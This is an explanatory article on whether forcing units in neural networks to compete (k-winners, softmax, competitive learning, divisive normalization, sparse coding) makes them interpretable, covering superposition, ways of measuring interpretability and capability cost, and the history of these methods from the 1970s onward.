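# Does forcing units to compete make neural networks interpretable, and what does it cost?

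## What competition between units means, and how interpretability and its cost are measured

When units compete in an artificial neural network, the simple computing elements of a layer suppress one another, so that only a few can respond strongly to any one input. Models of learning used this design in the 1970s, and it has since returned in language models as a possible route to interpretability, which means being able to work out what a network's internal parts do. Researchers hope that a unit that has to outcompete its neighbours will come to represent one recognisable thing, such as French text or the names of hockey players. Throughout, they have questioned whether the units become easier to interpret and how much ability the network loses.

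### Units, features and directions

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A unit, or neuron, is one element of a layer. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. An activation function then converts the pre-activation into the unit's activation, the number that goes on to the next layer. A common activation function, ReLU, keeps positive pre-activations and replaces negative ones with zero. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the network's outputs are.

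Most modern language models are transformers. They split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the stream and adds an update to it, so the stream at any depth is the token's starting numbers plus everything the layers have added so far (see the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Attention components move information between tokens. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) handles one token at a time, and its hidden elements are the units discussed here. If h is the residual stream at a token, the MLP computes pre-activations u = W₁h + b₁, applies the activation function to get the activations a, and adds W₂a + b₂ back to the stream. The MLP usually has several times more units than the stream has numbers.

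A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the text being in French. Researchers have not agreed on a stricter definition. Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature inside the network changes the network's behaviour. A feature may occupy a single unit or be a direction, which is a fixed pattern across many units that can be present more or less strongly.

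Looking for features in single units only makes sense where the architecture distinguishes the units' axes from other directions. The residual stream has no such distinction, because rotating all its axes and undoing the rotation in the weights that read from it would leave the outputs exactly the same. In an MLP, the activation function acts on each unit separately, which rules out such rotations. The unit axes there form a privileged basis, which makes features more likely to line up with units but doesn't guarantee that they will.

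A monosemantic unit responds to one coherent thing, while a polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated ones. Units are often polysemantic. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found a unit in a small language model that fired on "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated word sequences.

### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in networks small enough to draw. With two units as the axes and three equally important features, A, B and C, the best arrangement is a triangle, with A pointing along (1, 0), B along (−0.5, 0.87) and C along (−0.5, −0.87). The activations are the sum of the directions of the features present.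 The network reads a feature back by multiplying each unit's activation by the matching coordinate of that feature's direction, adding the products and applying ReLU.

| Features present | Activations of the two units | Read-out for A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, 0, 0 |
| B | (−0.5, 0.87) | 0, 1, 0 |
| C | (−0.5, −0.87) | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 |

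A feature that appears alone is recovered perfectly, because its overlap with the other two gives read-outs of −0.5, which ReLU sets to zero. Two features that appear together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel completely. The triangle therefore helps only if features rarely coincide. If each feature is present independently with probability p, and always at strength 1, the triangle's average squared error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. Giving A and B a unit each and replacing C with a constant guess has an error of p(1 − p). The two errors are equal at p = 1/3. At p = 0.5 the triangle's error is more than twice as large as the alternative's, but at p = 0.01 it is about 65 times smaller.

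The trained toy networks of Elhage and colleagues made the same switch. When features were common, the networks represented only the most important ones, and as features became rarer, they represented more of them. Many features of language are very rare (the name of a minor public figure may appear less than once in a million tokens), and a layer with thousands of units has room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions.

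Gurnee and colleagues found three units in one layer of a real model that each fired on "social security" and on many other things. None of them identified the phrase alone, but the sum of their activations separated it almost perfectly from every other word combination the researchers observed.

A polysemantic unit does not prove superposition, which Barez and colleagues call a hypothesis rather than an established fact in large language models. Features may instead lie at an angle to the units. For example, a layer can multiply two numbers through the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, using units that respond to their sum and difference. Someone who varied x and y separately would call those units mixed, even though the layer has no shortage of capacity. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, lists rotation of this kind, redundancy due to noise in training, and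 shortage of capacity as competing explanations, and reports that nobody has measured how much each contributes in a trained model. In 2026, researchers disagreed about how mixed ordinary units are.

The effect of competition depends heavily on why units have several meanings. If the features are only at an angle to the units, there is a unit for each feature, and the features can be aligned with the units without loss. If there are more features than units, units with one meaning each can cover only some of the features, and the rest must be lost or represented elsewhere.

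### A test for competition

Units in a layer compete if raising one unit's input lowers another unit's output while that other unit's own input stays the same. By this definition, ReLU units do not compete, even when many of them output zero on a given input, because each unit's activation depends only on its own pre-activation.

A penalty on total activity is a less obvious case of competition. It adds a multiple of the summed activations to the training loss. The layer's formula doesn't change, and in the trained network, raising one unit's input doesn't affect the others. The units compete only during training, when using two units for work that one could do increases the penalty. Elhage and colleagues found that such a penalty easily removed superposition from their toy networks, in effect by eliminating features below some threshold of importance, but it also increased the loss.

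The k-winners rule, also called TopK, keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero, which fully qualifies as competition. With k = 2, pre-activations of (3.0, 2.0, 1.5, 0.2) give outputs of (3.0, 2.0, 0, 0). Raising the third pre-activation from 1.5 to 1.9 changes no outputs, but raising it to 2.1 reduces the second unit's output from 2.0 to zero.

Softmax competes by degrees. It raises the constant e to the power of each pre-activation and divides by the total, so that every unit gets a share and the shares add up to one. Pre-activations of (2, 1, 0) give shares of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first rises to 3, the second unit's share falls to 0.11 with no change in its own input. The softmax linear unit, or SoLU, builds on this by multiplying each pre-activation by its share. (Every transformer already has a softmax in its attention components, but there it is tokens that compete,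 for weight in an average.)

A layer can pass the test without being sparse, that is, without most of its units being silent. Softmax shares, for example, never reach zero. LayerNorm, which recentres a layer's activations and rescales them to a standard size, passes in part, because raising a unit that is already strong lowers the other strong ones. But it does this by shrinking all the activations in proportion, which silences none of them.

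Units can compete for learning as well as for activity. This happens when one unit's success on an example reduces how much that example changes another unit's weights. In the purest form, only the winning unit learns, and its weights move closer to the input, which makes it more likely to win similar inputs later. TopK usually produces both kinds of competition, because no gradient passes through a unit whose output the rule has set to zero. But a layer could let all its units respond and still update only the strongest.

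Limiting the number of weights is different from making units compete. Barez and colleagues describe transformers in which training keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, in some cases more than 99% of the weights. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it easier to trace what feeds it. But raising one unit's input does not lower its neighbours' activity, and any number of units can be active together.

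### The argument for competition

The case for building competition into a network has four steps:

1. Competition leaves only a few units active on any input.
2. When few units are active, each of them stands for one thing.
3. Nothing important is left outside those units.
4. The price in ability is bearable.

TopK guarantees that only a few units are active, and softmax roughly does the same. It is much less certain that each unit will then have one meaning. Competition does favour concentrating a feature on one unit. If a rule keeps two winners out of four units, a feature of strength 4 placed on one unit, as (4, 0, 0, 0), is fully preserved. If the feature is spread as (2, 2, 2, 2), a pattern of the same length, half the units carrying it go to zero. But the winners can still work as a code in which the combination carries the meaning and no single unit does. A layer of 1,000 units that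 keeps 10 has about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of winners, which is ample room for such a code. The triangle above also shows that sharing does the least harm exactly when features are rare.

Features can also survive in places that the competition does not reach, such as activations too weak for anyone to inspect, attention, or the residual stream, which effectively has no units. If superposition was useful and competition really removed it, the loss should rise. A small rise in loss is therefore not enough to explain why a network became readable, because the network may have had spare capacity and features that were misaligned with its units, or it may have moved its other features to where they are harder to detect.

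### Measuring interpretability

The most direct way to measure interpretability is to ask people. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed three raters about 20 passages containing a unit's strongest activations, highlighted by strength. The raters, who were among the paper's authors, had a minute or two to decide whether a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. They did not know which model a unit came from, but they still applied different standards. One passed roughly 20% of ordinary units, while the other two passed roughly 40%.

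The bigger problem is that the rating ignores weaker activations. Gurnee and colleagues report that, in a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the polysemantic unit that fired on "prime factors" were on fragments of German words beginning "Schönhe". That meets the 80% threshold, so a rater would have passed the unit as interpretable. The toy networks suggest a reason. Many of their units had one main feature with a large weight and some minor ones with small weights, so strong activations looked pure and weak ones were a mixture. In a caveat added after publication, Elhage and colleagues said their rating was probably not a good guide for experiments on architecture. Competition between units makes large activations purer, so a network that uses it will score well on the rating whatever happens to the small ones.

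Language models can replace the rater. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of the 307,200 units in a version of GPT-2, then used the description to predict the unit's activations on text. A description's score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Over 1,000 units had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

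Even those descriptions were poor. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the descriptions of 300 of the roughly 1,700 units with such scores. The units fired on 64% of the text that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only 50% of the text on which the units fired. Within this group, descriptions with higher GPT-4 scores were not more accurate (the correlation was −0.1). This is because each score was based on only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random. Suppose a unit fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of the description is wrong, but the score will almost certainly be perfect, because five random excerpts will hardly ever contain "2001".

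Later scoring methods use the whole range of activations. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) gave a model a description of a unit and asked it which passages would activate the unit (detection), or which passages had the right tokens marked (fuzzing). The test passages included inactive examples and equal numbers of active ones from each of ten bands of activation strength. Descriptions written from only the strongest examples were crisp but did much worse in the weaker bands. The study also found that counting only the k most active units at each token made an ordinary network's units easier to describe. They still scored well below the entries of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to rewrite activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. Applying a winner rule after training therefore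 helps somewhat, but it is not the same as training the network with one.

A low score is ambiguous too, because the unit may track a single concept that people have no word for, or its role may be clear only from its effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a dictionary entry that made the model produce words about reputation, though no simple description fitted the inputs that activated it.

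Sparse probing starts with a feature that the researcher has chosen. Gurnee and colleagues labelled text for more than 100 features and trained simple classifiers to detect each one from the activations of at most k units. They judged each classifier by its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of true cases that it finds. If k = 1 does as well as k = 100, one unit represents the feature. If detection takes several units, the feature may be in superposition, or it may be a compound of simpler features. For example, a model could represent "living female soccer player" with three units that each represent one feature (living, female or soccer), and a one-unit probe would still do badly.

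Good results can also mislead, because they depend on which counterexamples the researcher chose. One unit detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations. The rest were for section headings, which are so rare in random text that they barely affected the score. Probes also can't measure features that nobody thought to label, so they can't show that nothing is left elsewhere.

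None of this shows that the network uses the information a unit carries. Ablation tests that by fixing the unit's activation, usually at zero, and measuring how much worse the network performs. When Gurnee and colleagues switched off a unit for French in a model with 70 million parameters (essentially weights), the loss on French text rose by 8%. Switching off a comparable unit in a model with 6.9 billion parameters raised it by 0.2%. The larger model has over 40 times as many units, so others may well have carried the same information. A small effect is therefore weak evidence against an interpretation. A large effect shows that the unit matters, but the unit could still have more than one meaning.

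Huang and colleagues used a more targeted test. They gave the model a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is", replaced one unit's activation with its value from a prompt about a different year, and checked whether the answer changed accordingly. They found little or no such effect for the units with the best GPT-4 scores.

### Measuring the cost

A model's capability tax is the performance it loses by being interpretable, or the extra size or computing it needs to make up for that. For language models, the usual starting point is the loss on ordinary text, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. This loss is measured in nats. If it is 0.05 nats higher, the typical probability on the correct token is about 5% lower.

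It is hard to tell from that whether 0.05 is a lot. A scaling law, a curve fitted to the losses of ordinary models of different sizes, turns the gap into something more tangible: the size of the ordinary model that would do equally well. On the curve that Elhage and colleagues used in the SoLU study, 0.01 nats corresponded in most cases to a model about 5% larger or smaller, at losses between 1.6 and 3 nats. A simple law of about that steepness, with a starting loss picked for illustration, is

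L(N) = 2.50 × (10⁹ / N)^0.08

where N is the number of parameters. An ordinary model with a billion parameters then has a loss of 2.50. Suppose an interpretable model of the same size has a loss of 2.55. Setting L(N) to 2.55 and solving gives N = 10⁹ × (2.50 / 2.55)^12.5, or about 780 million. The interpretable model performs like an ordinary one 22% smaller.

The same gap in loss corresponds to a larger share of the parameters in a larger model, because the curve flattens. This law predicts a loss of 1.70 at about 124 billion parameters, where a gap of 0.05 nats is equivalent to losing 30% of them. Loss averaged over all text can also hide a failure in one skill, so careful studies add tests of skills such as arithmetic and factual recall.

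Competition can change how much computing a model uses without changing its number of parameters, so comparing models with the same number of parameters can miss this difference. A TopK layer has to compute every pre-activation before it can pick the winners. It can skip the losers only in the second multiplication, W₂a, which saves at most about half of the MLP's computing. Weight-sparse training takes substantially more computing than ordinary training, according to Barez and colleagues.

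The choice of measure may even determine whether superposition is worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues argue that superposition helps a great deal when the number of units is fixed, but that the real constraint is computation. If a network only had to compute its active units, it could split each polysemantic unit into several dedicated ones with little or no extra computation. Mixture-of-experts models partly do this by dividing a layer into many sub-networks and running only a few for each token, so they can hold far more units than an ordinary model that uses the same amount of computation. Such a model might look wasteful when measured by parameter count but efficient when measured by computation.

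## Competitive learning: one winner per input (1973–1990)

Competitive learning trains a layer of units without labels. In the standard version, only the unit that wins an input learns from it, so different units specialise in different kinds of input.

*Self-Organization of Orientation Sensitive Cells in the Striate Cortex* (von der Malsburg, 1973) introduced an influential early model from neuroscience. It aimed to explain how some cells in the visual cortex of cats and monkeys could come to respond to bars of light at one orientation without genes specifying every connection. The model simulated 169 excitatory and 169 inhibitory cells, with input from a "retina" of 19 fibres. Each active excitatory cell excited its immediate neighbours and, through the inhibitory cells, suppressed others slightly further away. The fibres' connections to the cells started with random strengths. When a fibre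 and a cell were active together, the connection between them grew stronger. The program then rescaled all the cell's incoming connections to keep their sum constant, so some could strengthen only if others weakened.

There were nine stimuli, representing bars at different orientations. The training changed the 169 excitatory cells as follows:

| Presentations of the full set | Silent cells | Cells with one range of orientations | Cells with several separate ranges |
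|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 87 | 70 |
| 20 | 43 | 118 | 8 |
| 100 | 21 | 147 | 1 |

In modern terms, polysemantic cells almost disappeared. But in 20 cases a cell still received enough excitation to respond to a second range of orientations, and only inhibition from other cells suppressed that response. So a cell that responded to only one range of orientations didn't always have connections that were equally selective.

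Stephen Grossberg showed in 1976 that competing units settle into a stable division of the inputs if the inputs are sparse enough or there are enough units. Otherwise, the division can keep shifting. Teuvo Kohonen's self-organizing map, from 1982, arranges the units on a grid and trains the winner's neighbours along with the winner, so that nearby units come to represent similar inputs.

### The rule, and a run by hand

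In *Competitive Learning* (1986), a book chapter based on their 1985 paper, David Rumelhart and David Zipser reduced these models to a simple rule:

1. Every unit computes its response to the input.
2. The unit with the largest response outputs 1, and the others output 0.
3. The winner's weights w move a fraction g of the way towards the input x, so that w becomes w + g(x − w). The other units' weights stay the same.

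Rumelhart and Zipser gave every unit the same total weight. Frank Rosenblatt, who invented an early neural network called the perceptron, had let weights grow without limit in his first attempt at unsupervised learning. The class that started with the most patterns eventually captured all of them.

If all inputs have the same length, and all weight vectors do too, the unit whose weights are nearest to the input responds most strongly. For vectors of any length, the nearest unit still has the largest value if each unit computes w·x − |w|²/2, which is an ordinary pre-activation with a bias of −|w|²/2.

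This example uses four points, A = (0, 8), B = (2, 8), C = (8, 0) and D = (8, 2). Unit 1 starts with weights (4, 6) and unit 2 with (6, 4), and g is 0.5.

| Input | Squared distance to unit 1 | Squared distance to unit 2 | Winner | Winner's new weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 52 | Unit 1 | (2, 7) |
| C | 85 | 20 | Unit 2 | (7, 2) |
| B | 1 | 61 | Unit 1 | (2, 7.5) |
| D | 66.25 | 1 | Unit 2 | (7.5, 2) |
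| A | 4.25 | 92.25 | Unit 1 | (1, 7.75) |
| C | 109.06 | 4.25 | Unit 2 | (7.75, 1) |

Unit 1 now represents A and B, and unit 2 represents C and D. With g fixed at 0.5, the weights would keep swinging around (1, 8) and (8, 1), the midpoints of the two pairs. A smaller g makes the swings smaller. If g is 1/n on a unit's nth win, its weights are exactly the average of all the inputs it has won.

Competitive learning is nearly the same as k-means, a standard clustering method. K-means assigns every point to the nearest of a set of centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Competitive learning does this one point at a time. It also performs vector quantization, a form of compression that replaces each input with the number of the nearest entry in a fixed list. The compression error is the squared distance between the input and that entry. Only the nearest entry affects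 the error, and moving it straight towards the input reduces the error fastest, so the learning rule is gradient descent on the compression error. In the example, the total error over the four points falls from 56 to 4.25 in six steps, and the lowest possible value with two units is 4.

### How readable the units were

A trained unit is easy to interpret because its weights show its typical input. Rumelhart and Zipser showed that if all inputs have the same number of active lines, a unit's weight on each line settles at a value proportional to the probability that the line is active when the unit wins. This removes the need to search for the inputs that activate the unit most. There are also no weak activations to interpret, because a losing unit outputs exactly zero.

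In one experiment, Rumelhart and Zipser presented the letter pairs AA, AB, BA and BB as patterns of dots. With two units, one came to respond to pairs beginning with A and the other to pairs beginning with B. In some runs, the units divided the pairs by the second letter instead. With four units, each responded to one pair. So the number of units determined whether a unit represented a single letter or a pair.

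But the clusters weren't always ones that a person would recognise. Rumelhart and Zipser also trained two units on the six horizontal and six vertical lines of a 6 × 6 grid, hoping to get one unit for each direction. Instead, each unit typically responded to three horizontal and three vertical lines, so the units couldn't be used to tell the two directions apart. This happened because the learning rule groups lines by overlap, and parallel lines share no points, while every horizontal line crosses every vertical one.

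In another experiment, the inputs were pairs of neighbouring points on a grid, and four units competed for them. Three units came to respond to compact square regions, but the fourth responded to two unconnected regions. So even with one winner per input, a unit can have more than one meaning. Each unit stands for a set of inputs, and that set is coherent only if the data fall into natural groups, similarity in the input matches similarity in meaning, and the number of units is suitable.

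### Dead units

A unit that never wins never learns, so it stays useless. In the example above, suppose unit 1 starts at (4, 4) and unit 2 at (−8, −8). Unit 1 wins the first input and then stays in the region between the four points, where its squared distance to any of them is at most 128. Unit 2's squared distance to any of them is at least 320, so it never wins. Unit 1 keeps moving around the middle of all four points and represents neither pair.

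Rumelhart and Zipser ran into this problem with their letter patterns, which left many input lines permanently inactive. A unit that started with most of its weight on those lines could lose every competition. The two remedies they tried worked about equally well.

The first remedy, leaky learning, also moves the losers towards the input, but much more slowly. In their experiments, the losers learned at a tenth of the winner's rate. If unit 2 moves 5% of the way towards each input it loses, and the points come in the order A, C, B, D, it wins for the first time on the seventh pass. The two units then divide the points into the same pairs as before.

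The second remedy, later known as a "conscience", gives each unit a threshold that rises when it wins and falls when it loses. This handicaps frequent winners until other units start to win. But it also pushes units towards winning equally often even when the data are uneven. If 90% of inputs belong to one natural group and 10% to another, two units can win equally often only if they share the large group. Rumelhart and Zipser acknowledged that varying thresholds could distort the learning somewhat.

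Von der Malsburg's model could activate dead units because neighbouring cells excited each other. One cell that was still silent after 20 presentations later received enough excitation from its neighbours to fire, and it became sharply tuned. Dead units have remained a problem, including in language models, where researchers have revived them by resampling their weights.

### What a single winner cannot represent

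If exactly one of N units is active at a time, and its output is always 1, the layer has only N possible states. *Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) calls this a local code. It is simple to decode because each active unit can be understood on its own, but it can represent far fewer situations than a brain has to tell apart.

Allowing k winners instead of one increases the number of states to "N choose k", the number of ways to pick k units from N:

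C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!)

A layer of 100 units with one winner has 100 possible states, so it can carry at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information. With five winners, or 5% of the units, it has 75,287,520 possible states and can carry about 26 bits, about four times as much. If any number of units could be active, the layer could carry 100 bits, but understanding its state might require looking at all the units together.

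A layer with one winner per input needs a separate unit for every combination of features it distinguishes. Suppose every input is a square, circle or triangle coloured red, green or blue. The layer needs nine units to distinguish all the inputs, and each unit has to represent a combination, such as "red square". No unit can represent red alone, because if it won for every red shape, the layer's output wouldn't show which shape it was. With two winners, six units are enough, three for colours and three for shapes. For ten colours, ten shapes and ten sizes, a layer with one winner needs 1,000 units, while a layer with three winners needs 30.

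The "red square" unit would pass a test for monosemanticity, but anything that depends on redness needs input from three separate units. If the network learns that red squares are dangerous by strengthening the connection from that unit, it learns nothing about red circles. In *Sparse Coding in the Primate Cortex*, Földiák (2002) lists this lack of generalisation as a serious weakness of local codes, and fast learning and no interference between memories as their advantages. Rumelhart and Zipser's letter pairs show the same trade-off. With two units, the network recorded only one letter of each pair, while with four it recorded both but had no unit for either letter alone.

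One solution is to divide the layer into several groups, each with its own winner. Ten groups of ten units have 10¹⁰ possible states, or about 33 bits. Rumelhart and Zipser used such groups, but their basic rule did not ensure that different groups would learn different features. To address this, Mozer's *Discovering Discrete Distributed Representations with Iterative Competitive Learning* runs the groups in sequence. After each group picks its winner, the network subtracts the winner's weights from the input, so the next group has to represent what is left.

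Units for combinations are sometimes useful, because some combinations matter in their own right. Spratling and Johnson (2004) argue in *Neural Coding Strategies and Mechanisms of Competition* that a population of neurons needs to be able to learn both local and distributed representations, depending on the task.

### Földiák's network: inhibition that depends on correlation

In 1990, Peter Földiák published a network in which several units could win at once, without a fixed number of winners. Its units inhibit each other, but the strength of the inhibition is learned separately for each pair. The University of Miyazaki's lecture notes on the network, *自己組織化神経回路モデル (3)* (2009), give its three learning rules. Let xⱼ be an input, yᵢ a unit's output (close to 0 or 1), and p the fraction of the time that each unit should be active. After each input:

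- the weight qᵢⱼ from input j to unit i changes by βyᵢ(xⱼ − qᵢⱼ)
- the inhibition between units i and j changes by α(yᵢyⱼ − p²)
- the threshold of unit i changes by γ(yᵢ − p)

The constants α, β and γ set the speed of learning. The first rule is ordinary competitive learning, except that it applies to every active unit. The third, like a conscience mechanism, makes units that are active too often harder to activate.

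The second rule, which is new, adjusts the inhibition between units. If two units are each active on 1/8 of inputs and are independent, they will be active together on 1/64 of inputs, or p². The rule strengthens the inhibition between two units when they are active together more often than that, and weakens it when they are active together less often. This is called anti-Hebbian learning, because Hebbian learning strengthens excitation between units that are active together. The rule therefore pushes units that detect the same thing to detect different things, but still allows units that detect unrelated things to be active together.

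Földiák tested the network on images of 8 × 8 pixels containing any mixture of the 16 possible horizontal and vertical lines, each present with probability 1/8. A layer with one winner would need 65,536 units, one for each possible mixture, to distinguish them all. Földiák's network had 16 units, and each came to represent a single line. The test was favourable because the images were made of independent parts and the network had exactly one unit for each part.

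The second, harder test used 82 printed characters, which appeared as often as they do in English text, and again only 16 units. After training, each character activated between zero and four units, and common characters tended to activate fewer. The network produced only 48 different patterns, so it could not distinguish some characters. For example, "k", "B", "R" and "F" all activated the same two units. But most of the characters it confused were rare, so little information was lost. The characters carried 4.34 bits on average, and the patterns carried 4.22. If exactly one of the 16 units had won for each character, the output could have carried at most 4 bits.

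The extra capacity came from representing each character with a combination of units, which makes single units less informative. A unit that is active for several characters may represent a stroke they share, or it may have no simple description. Földiák later pointed out that a code that assigns each item a random set of active units can be exactly as sparse as one whose units stand for meaningful properties. Only a code with meaningful units shows how two items are alike or describes a new item in terms of familiar properties.

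*Unsupervised learning by a nonlinear network with Hebbian excitatory and anti-Hebbian inhibitory neurons* (2018) describes a related network in which adjusting the competition between incoming connections makes the learned features look more like parts or more like whole items. Separate settings for the inhibitory neurons control how sparse and how correlated the activity is.

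## Graded competition: divisive normalization and sparse coding (1992–2012)

Two 1990s models of the visual cortex use graded competition, which lets many units stay active at once. In divisive normalization, the total activity of a group of units suppresses each unit in the group. In sparse coding, a unit mainly suppresses others that represent similar things.

### Heeger's equation

Simple cells in the visual cortex respond to bars and edges at a particular place and orientation. Neuroscientists had modelled each cell as a weighted sum of the light reaching it, with negative results set to zero. Heeger (1992), in *Normalization of cell responses in cat striate cortex*, added mutual inhibition to this model. The general form of the equation is

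Rⱼ = γDⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ Dₖⁿ)

Here Rⱼ is the response of unit j, and Dⱼ is its driving input, the weighted sum with negative values set to zero. The sum in the denominator runs over a pool of units that includes unit j. γ sets the largest possible response, and σ determines how strong the input must be before the response levels off. Heeger set the exponent n to 2. The exponent that best fits recorded cells is usually between 1 and 3.5, with an average of about 2.

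The equation explained several findings from experiments with gratings, patterns of light and dark bars. A cell's response levels off as the contrast between the bars increases, because the numerator and the denominator grow together. It levels off even when the cell responds only weakly to the grating's orientation, so the cell has not simply reached its maximum firing rate. Adding a second grating at right angles reduces the response, even if the cell doesn't respond to that grating alone, because the second grating adds only to the denominator. A grating around the area that the cell responds to can reduce the response in the same way. When two gratings overlap and one has much higher contrast, the whole population's activity mostly reflects that one.

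The following table applies the equation to two units, with γ and σ both equal to 1.

| Driving inputs | n | Denominator | Responses | Ratio of responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 1 | 1 + 4 + 1 = 6 | 0.67, 0.17 | 4 to 1 |
| (4, 1) | 2 | 1 + 16 + 1 = 18 | 0.89, 0.06 | 16 to 1 |
| (8, 2) | 2 | 1 + 64 + 4 = 69 | 0.93, 0.06 | 16 to 1 |

If the first unit were inactive, an input of 1 would give the second unit a response of 0.5 with either exponent. The first unit's activity cuts this to 0.17 or 0.06, depending on the exponent, which shows that the units compete. Doubling both inputs hardly changes the responses, so the model can represent a grating's orientation in much the same way at different contrasts.

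### Why a shared denominator does not separate features

When all units share the same denominator, division scales their activations by the same factor, which changes the length of the activation vector but not its direction. In the example, the sharpening comes entirely from the exponent. Squaring the inputs without dividing would give 16 and 1, the same ratio as with division.

So division can't separate features that are mixed together in the units. A feature spread evenly over four units stays spread evenly over them, and a unit whose weights make it respond to two unrelated things still responds to both. *Modeling Simple-Cell Direction Selectivity With Normalized, Half-Squared, Linear Operators* (Heeger, 1993) likewise attributes a cell's preference for one direction of movement to its weights, and uses squaring and normalization to explain why its responses are not simple sums.

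Nor does the division necessarily lose any information. With n = 1, the responses in the example add up to 5/6. If S is the sum of the inputs, the responses must add up to S/(1 + S), so S is 5, and multiplying each response by 6 recovers the inputs (4, 1). If σ were zero, the responses would always add up to 1 and the overall strength would be lost, but the direction would still survive. (The same algebra applies to the softmax linear unit in language models, where a later LayerNorm can cancel the shared denominator.)

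Division can still change which inputs activate a unit most. Suppose n = 1 and σ = 1. One input drives a unit at 5 and the rest of its pool at a total of 10, while another drives the unit at 4 and the rest at 1. The first input activates the unit more strongly without division, but with division the unit's response is 5/16, or 0.31, to the first and 4/6, or 0.67, to the second. The unit's strongest activations are now on inputs that drive it much more than the rest of its pool. These activations might look purer to a person rating the unit, even though its weights haven't changed.

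Training with normalization could also produce different weights, because the gradient passes through the denominator. The argument about direction applies to a network with fixed weights, so we can't use it to predict which features a network will learn.

The direction of the vector can change if the units have different pools. In a more general version of the equation, each unit k has its own weight αⱼₖ in the pool of unit j:

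Rⱼ = γDⱼⁿ / (σⁿ + Σₖ αⱼₖDₖⁿ)

Unequal weights can sharpen the differences between units or flatten them. With inputs of (4, 1) again and n = 1, the ratio of the responses falls from 4 to 1.3 if the first unit has no weight in the second unit's pool, because the second unit's response is then 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. If the first unit has a weight of 4 there, the second unit's response is 1/(1 + 16 + 1), or 0.06, and the ratio rises to 12.

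In Heeger's 1993 simulation of 240 cells, cells that differed only in their preferred orientation shared a denominator, but cells that preferred finer or coarser bars had different ones.

### Making responses more independent

Schwartz and Simoncelli (2001), in *Natural signal statistics and sensory gain control*, proposed that the weights in the pool should reflect how signals in the world vary together. They passed natural images and sounds through sets of linear filters, each of which computes a weighted sum, as a simple cell does in the older model. The responses of two filters could be uncorrelated but still dependent. A strong response from one predicted a strong response from the other, but not whether it would be positive or negative. Both filters tended to respond strongly around the eyes in a photograph, for example. White noise produced no such relationship.

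To remove this dependence, they divided each filter's squared response by a prediction of its size:

Rᵢ = Lᵢ² / (σ² + Σⱼ wᵢⱼLⱼ²)

Here Lᵢ is filter i's own response, and the sum runs over neighbouring filters. The weights wᵢⱼ were fitted to the statistics of natural images or sounds, so that filters whose responses usually grew together suppressed each other more. After division, the spread of one filter's responses was roughly the same however strongly another filter responded.

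The weights also made the model behave like real cells, although Schwartz and Simoncelli had not fitted them to recordings. Edges in natural images tend to continue in the same direction, so neighbouring filters with the same orientation acquired large weights. A surrounding grating therefore suppressed a model cell more when the grating was parallel to the central one than when it was perpendicular, as happens in a monkey's visual cortex. With equal weights, the model would have suppressed the cell equally in both cases.

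Units can be independent of each other, though, without each having one meaning in terms of the input. Suppose features A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. One unit is active when A is present, and another is active when exactly one of the two is present. The units are independent, and together they preserve all the information about A and B, but the second unit is active both for A without B and for B without A.

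Units can also have one meaning each without being independent. Feathers and beaks usually appear together, so a unit for feathers and a unit for beaks would tend to be active together. Pressure towards independence could even make such units less likely. In Schwartz and Simoncelli's model, normalization changed the shape of a cell's tuning at high contrast, but a fixed linear filter still determined its basic preference.

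### Sparse coding

Sparse coding learns the features themselves. In 1996, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, described an image patch x as a sum of patterns φᵢ, each multiplied by the activation aᵢ of one unit. Their method minimises

E = |x − Σᵢ aᵢφᵢ|² + λ Σᵢ S(aᵢ)

The first term is the squared error in rebuilding the patch. The second penalises activity spread over many units, and λ sets the weight of this penalty relative to accuracy. One function they tried for S was the absolute value of the activation. With that choice, the penalty is 4 for activations of (4, 0, 0, 0) and 8 for (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length.

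For each patch, the method first finds the activations that minimise E. It then changes the patterns slightly to reduce the average E over many patches. The penalty therefore applies to every input the network processes, so the units still compete after training.

Olshausen and Field first tested the method on artificial images made from known patterns, only a few of which appeared strongly in each image. The method recovered the patterns even when they overlapped. This is good evidence that competition can give each feature its own unit, but only for images that are sums of a few patterns.

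They then trained 192 units on patches of 16 × 16 pixels from ten photographs of natural surroundings. After training, most of the patterns resembled short edges or bars, each at one position, orientation and scale. Principal component analysis, a standard method that finds uncorrelated patterns, produced patterns that mostly spread across the whole patch and looked nothing like the preferred stimuli of simple cells.

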